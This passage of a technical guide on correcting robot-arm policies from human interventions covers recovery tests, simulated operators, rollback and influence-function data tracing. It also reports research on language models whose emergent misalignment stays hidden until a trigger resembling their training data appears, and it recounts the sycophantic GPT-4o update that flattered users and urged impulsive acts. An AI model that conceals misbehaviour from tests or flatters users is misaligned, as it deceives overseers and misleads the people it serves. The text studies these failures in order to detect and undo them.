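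The responsive setting looks best on the teaching count alone, but it fails after a single mistake and needs 29 right corrections to recover from ten wrong ones. The constant gain does fairly well on both the teaching and recovery counts, but it fails after two wrong corrections in a row. The engineer should therefore also record how many mistakes it takes to break the behaviour.

Random mistakes are a much easier test than systematic ones. If each of the ten wrong corrections is 2 mm to the left or right at random, the cautious policy ends up outside its tolerance only about 2% of the time, whereas ten systematic mistakes always put it outside.

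### When a mistake only seems to have gone

A low restoration count can also mean that training never erased the old skill. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) trained large pretrained robot models on one task after another. Even when a model seemed to have lost an earlier task, a few steps of fine-tuning restored it. This recovery doesn't show how fast the model would learn a new task.

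The resistance to forgetting depended on replaying old data. On one set of simulated tasks, average success on earlier tasks fell by about 70 percentage points when a model trained only on the newest task, but did not fall when it also replayed a fifth of the old data. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) also found severe forgetting when models trained on a sequence of real-world demonstrations without measures like replay. The test therefore covers the whole task as well as the twist.

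Research on language models suggests that a mistake can also remain hidden. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that 200 good examples fully suppressed the effect after training on insecure code. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 good examples. The models could pass the standard tests but still behaved badly when the question resembled the original training data, for instance when the answer had to be a Python string.

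In another of their experiments, a fifth of the training data was poisonous fish recipes and the rest was harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. These experiments tested chatbots, so they don't show that a robot arm's mistakes also appear only in particular conditions. Still, it takes little effort to repeat the unaided test under the conditions of the original mistake, with the same lighting, socket angle and starting tilt.

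The right corrections should also resemble the wrong ones in everything except the action under test. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a handful of good examples reversed emergent misalignment almost immediately. Most of this effect came from a difference in response length, and after the researchers removed that difference, models could again be repeatedly misaligned and realigned. On the arm, slow wrong corrections followed by fast right ones could produce a similar illusion.

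### A simulated operator that behaves more like a person

The test takes dozens of training runs, which is too many for people to supervise, so the teachers have to be simulated. Many of the simulated teachers in earlier sections gave the wrong answer with a fixed probability, such as 20%. This leaves out three features of real operators. People tend to step in after the robot has got into difficulty, so their mistakes are concentrated in a few states. They also react late, so the correction may apply to a different state from the one where the robot went wrong, and they can be biased.

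Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated operator from their recordings of eight people. It uses the reference policy's estimate of future reward, V*, and compares the current state with the state nine steps earlier:

$$\Pr(\text{takeover}) = \begin{cases}0.599 & \text{if } V^*(s_t)-V^*(s_{t-9}) < -0.158\\ \beta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where β is a separate probability for takeovers at other times. The researchers chose the nine steps and the threshold by trying many combinations and keeping the one that best predicted when people took over. After a takeover, the simulated operator stays in control for a time drawn from the shorter three quarters of the human takeovers. Its actions come from a partly trained policy that succeeds 50–70% of the time.

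The researchers describe the rule as detecting stalled progress, but the negative threshold seems to require an actual setback. If success has a value of 1 and each step of delay reduces that value by 1%, a robot 50 steps from the goal has a value of 0.61. If the robot stays where it is, the value doesn't change and the condition isn't met. The condition is met only if the value falls to about 0.45, or 80 steps from the goal, as might happen if the arm dropped the plug.

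To validate the rule, the researchers ranked the six learning methods from their four-person test by final success. The simulated operator produced the same ranking (rank correlation 1.0), but other simulated operators changed it. HIL-SERL improved when takeovers were random, while an operator that reacted to individual bad actions favoured HG-DAgger. An engineer who relied on that last operator might have chosen to copy corrections that real people perform poorly.

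A perfect correlation from four people and six methods is limited evidence. HIL-SERL and RLIF both failed to learn with the human operators, so their relative order means little, and three of the six methods were versions of Q-OIL with or without its bonus and copying term. The same ranking also doesn't imply the same success rates. The predictions of individual takeovers are poor too, although they are right about twice as often as random ones.

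It also needs a good reference policy, which an engineer with a new task won't have outside a simulation. Its corrections come from a policy that is broadly trying to do the task, so they don't reflect any misconception. To test systematic mistakes, the engineer has to add a misconception, for example by reversing the twist at the chosen socket angles, and should also add the actual operators' reaction time. The engineer can then use a few runs with real people to check whether the preferred setting still does best.

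### Signs of trouble in ordinary use

**When success falls as corrections accumulate**, one likely cause is bad corrections. On SiLRI's knot task, HG-DAgger got worse as poor interventions entered the data. Another likely cause is the data recorded after an intervention ends. *RaC* (2025) found in simulation that performance improved faster with more data when each attempt ended as soon as the human intervention did. It suggests that an attempt that continues after the intervention reaches states the policy would not have reached alone, so the later data is misleading. To separate these causes, the engineer can retrain from the same starting point, once without the recent corrections and once without the steps that followed them.

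Sometimes the training has gone on too long. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that language models learned their target task before they developed emergent misalignment. In most cases, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of the task performance. A robot policy may not follow the same pattern, but this is easy to test with saved checkpoints.

When operators keep making the same correction in one state, the engineer should compare the policy's action there before and after training on the correction. If the action hardly changed, the gain is probably too low, or a critic is filtering out the correction. If it changed and later changed back, other data is reversing the change, perhaps stale advice or another operator's corrections. If it changed to the right action and stayed there, the operator may be stepping in needlessly, or may be reacting to something the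 cameras don't capture, in which case no setting will help.

**If interventions become rarer but unaided success doesn't improve**, the policy may be avoiding takeovers, or the operator may have stopped watching, as in the previous section. In a healthy run, interventions fall and unaided success rises. On a ring-transfer task, Lin and colleagues report that the share of control given to the learned policy rose from 36% to 91% while its success in separate tests rose from zero to 88%. Too much intervention can leave an arm that does well with help but fails alone. Zhao and colleagues found that taking over at every minor mistake made the policy rely too much on human help.

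### Rolling back and retraining

To undo a mistake the policy has already learned, the engineer has to restore a version from before the mistake and remove the bad correction from the buffer before training resumes. Both steps are needed because deleting the correction doesn't remove its effect from the weights, and a restored policy will relearn the mistake if it trains on the same buffer.

Rolling back a mistake requires regular checkpoints of everything the system learns, including the critic and any model of the operator's behaviour. To find the last good checkpoint, the engineer can run the unaided test on the middle one, then repeat the process in the later half if it passes or the earlier half if it fails. With 64 checkpoints this takes about six tests, provided the behaviour changed only once.

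The engineer then removes the bad data, using the operator's identity and the policy version stored with each correction to find it. The engineer also has to remove recordings in which the arm repeated the mistake by itself.

The program then trains the restored policy on the remaining data, which brings back most of what it had learned since the checkpoint. The policy may still need new, accurate corrections in the affected states, because removing the bad ones leaves a gap in the training data. If the mistake came from the prior policy, going back to a checkpoint won't help.

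### Tracing a failure to the data behind it

Sometimes the arm fails and nobody knows which corrections caused the failure. The most direct test would be to remove one correction, retrain and see what changes, but testing 500 corrections this way takes 500 training runs. *Influence functions* use a single trained policy to estimate what removing each correction would change.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, apply them to robot demonstrations. The influence of a training action a in state s on an action a′ that the robot later took in state s′ is

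$$I = -\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a'\mid s')^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(s,a)$$

where ℓ is the copying loss for the training action and H describes how the total loss curves around the current weights. A positive value means that giving the training action more weight would make the robot more likely to do what it did.

The program runs the policy many times and, for each demonstration, adds these influences from successful attempts and subtracts those from failed ones. For example, if a demonstration has a total influence of 0.2 on one success and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 on three failures, its average score is (0.2 − 1.2)/4 = −0.25, which makes it a candidate for removal.

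In one test, a real robot arm had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. In two thirds of the demonstrations, the demonstrator slid the bin, and in the rest they picked it up. The trained policy always slid it. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, and sliding failed every time. A new policy trained on data selected by CUPID succeeded in 84–88% of attempts. A method that selected demonstrations for quality didn't solve the problem, because the pick-up demonstrations varied more and so looked worse. An engineer who filters corrections by consistency could discard useful ones for the same reason.

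In a second test, the robot had to pull a book from a shelf, and the background colour had become linked to the wrong way of pulling. Selecting the data raised success from 44% to 84%. On a rope-knotting task, success improved by 38%. The real-robot tests used 25 attempts to compute the scores and another 25 to evaluate each policy, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gain from zero on the bin task is far too large to be chance.

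Removing data can also do harm. On one simulated task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse, while on another about 15% of the data was enough. CUPID doesn't determine how much to remove. Its experiments used only demonstrations that ended in success, so they don't show how well it finds the mistakes of a novice who takes over for a few seconds. An engineer could score each takeover the same way, but would need to confirm the result by retraining.

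Computing the scores takes about as much computation as training the policy, and for very large models it used to take far more. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the computation for a model with billions of weights and 50 tasks from about 8,055 to 26 GPU-hours. On six real tasks, training on the best two thirds of the data raised average success from 60% to 68%. With 150 attempts per policy, that difference could be chance, but the advantage over removing a third at random, which gave 50%, is much clearer. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) warns that simple influence scores on robot data are noisy and tend to pick redundant examples. It scores each training action by its greatest influence on any one validation example instead of its average influence, which could hide an action that matters in one rare state.

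Tracing a correction's effect is harder when the policy keeps learning, because each correction also affects later updates and the data the robot collects later. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a different method from RLIF, follows an example's effect through later rounds of training. In a simulated moon lander, some examples that looked harmful in the short term helped in the long term. The method's scores only weakly predicted the actual effect of removing data, with a correlation of about 0.2 on two walking robots, though an older method that ignored later updates did worse. The learning algorithm also collected fresh data each round, unlike systems that replay a correction for weeks.

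Such scores help decide which corrections an expert should look at first, but they aren't reliable enough for automatic deletion. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) found that removing every example with a negative score often worked less well than removing only some, probably because the effects of individual examples don't simply add up.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented rollback after training on ordinary people's feedback is OpenAI's reversal of an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The update made the model noticeably *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

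OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning, with several weighted reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also included changes to the use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes, including the ratings, had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had likely amplified the shift. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI reported no experiment that removed only the ratings, so their share of the effect is unknown.

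OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead, which it later called the wrong decision. Its user trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a bias that users share would raise both the training reward and the test result. Similarly, operators who learned from the same faulty instruction sheet would approve of each other's corrections.

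By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the full rollback took about 24 hours. In an earlier post, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also describes the company's plans to refine its training methods to steer the model away from sycophancy. OpenAI has since committed to testing for sycophancy before release and to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.
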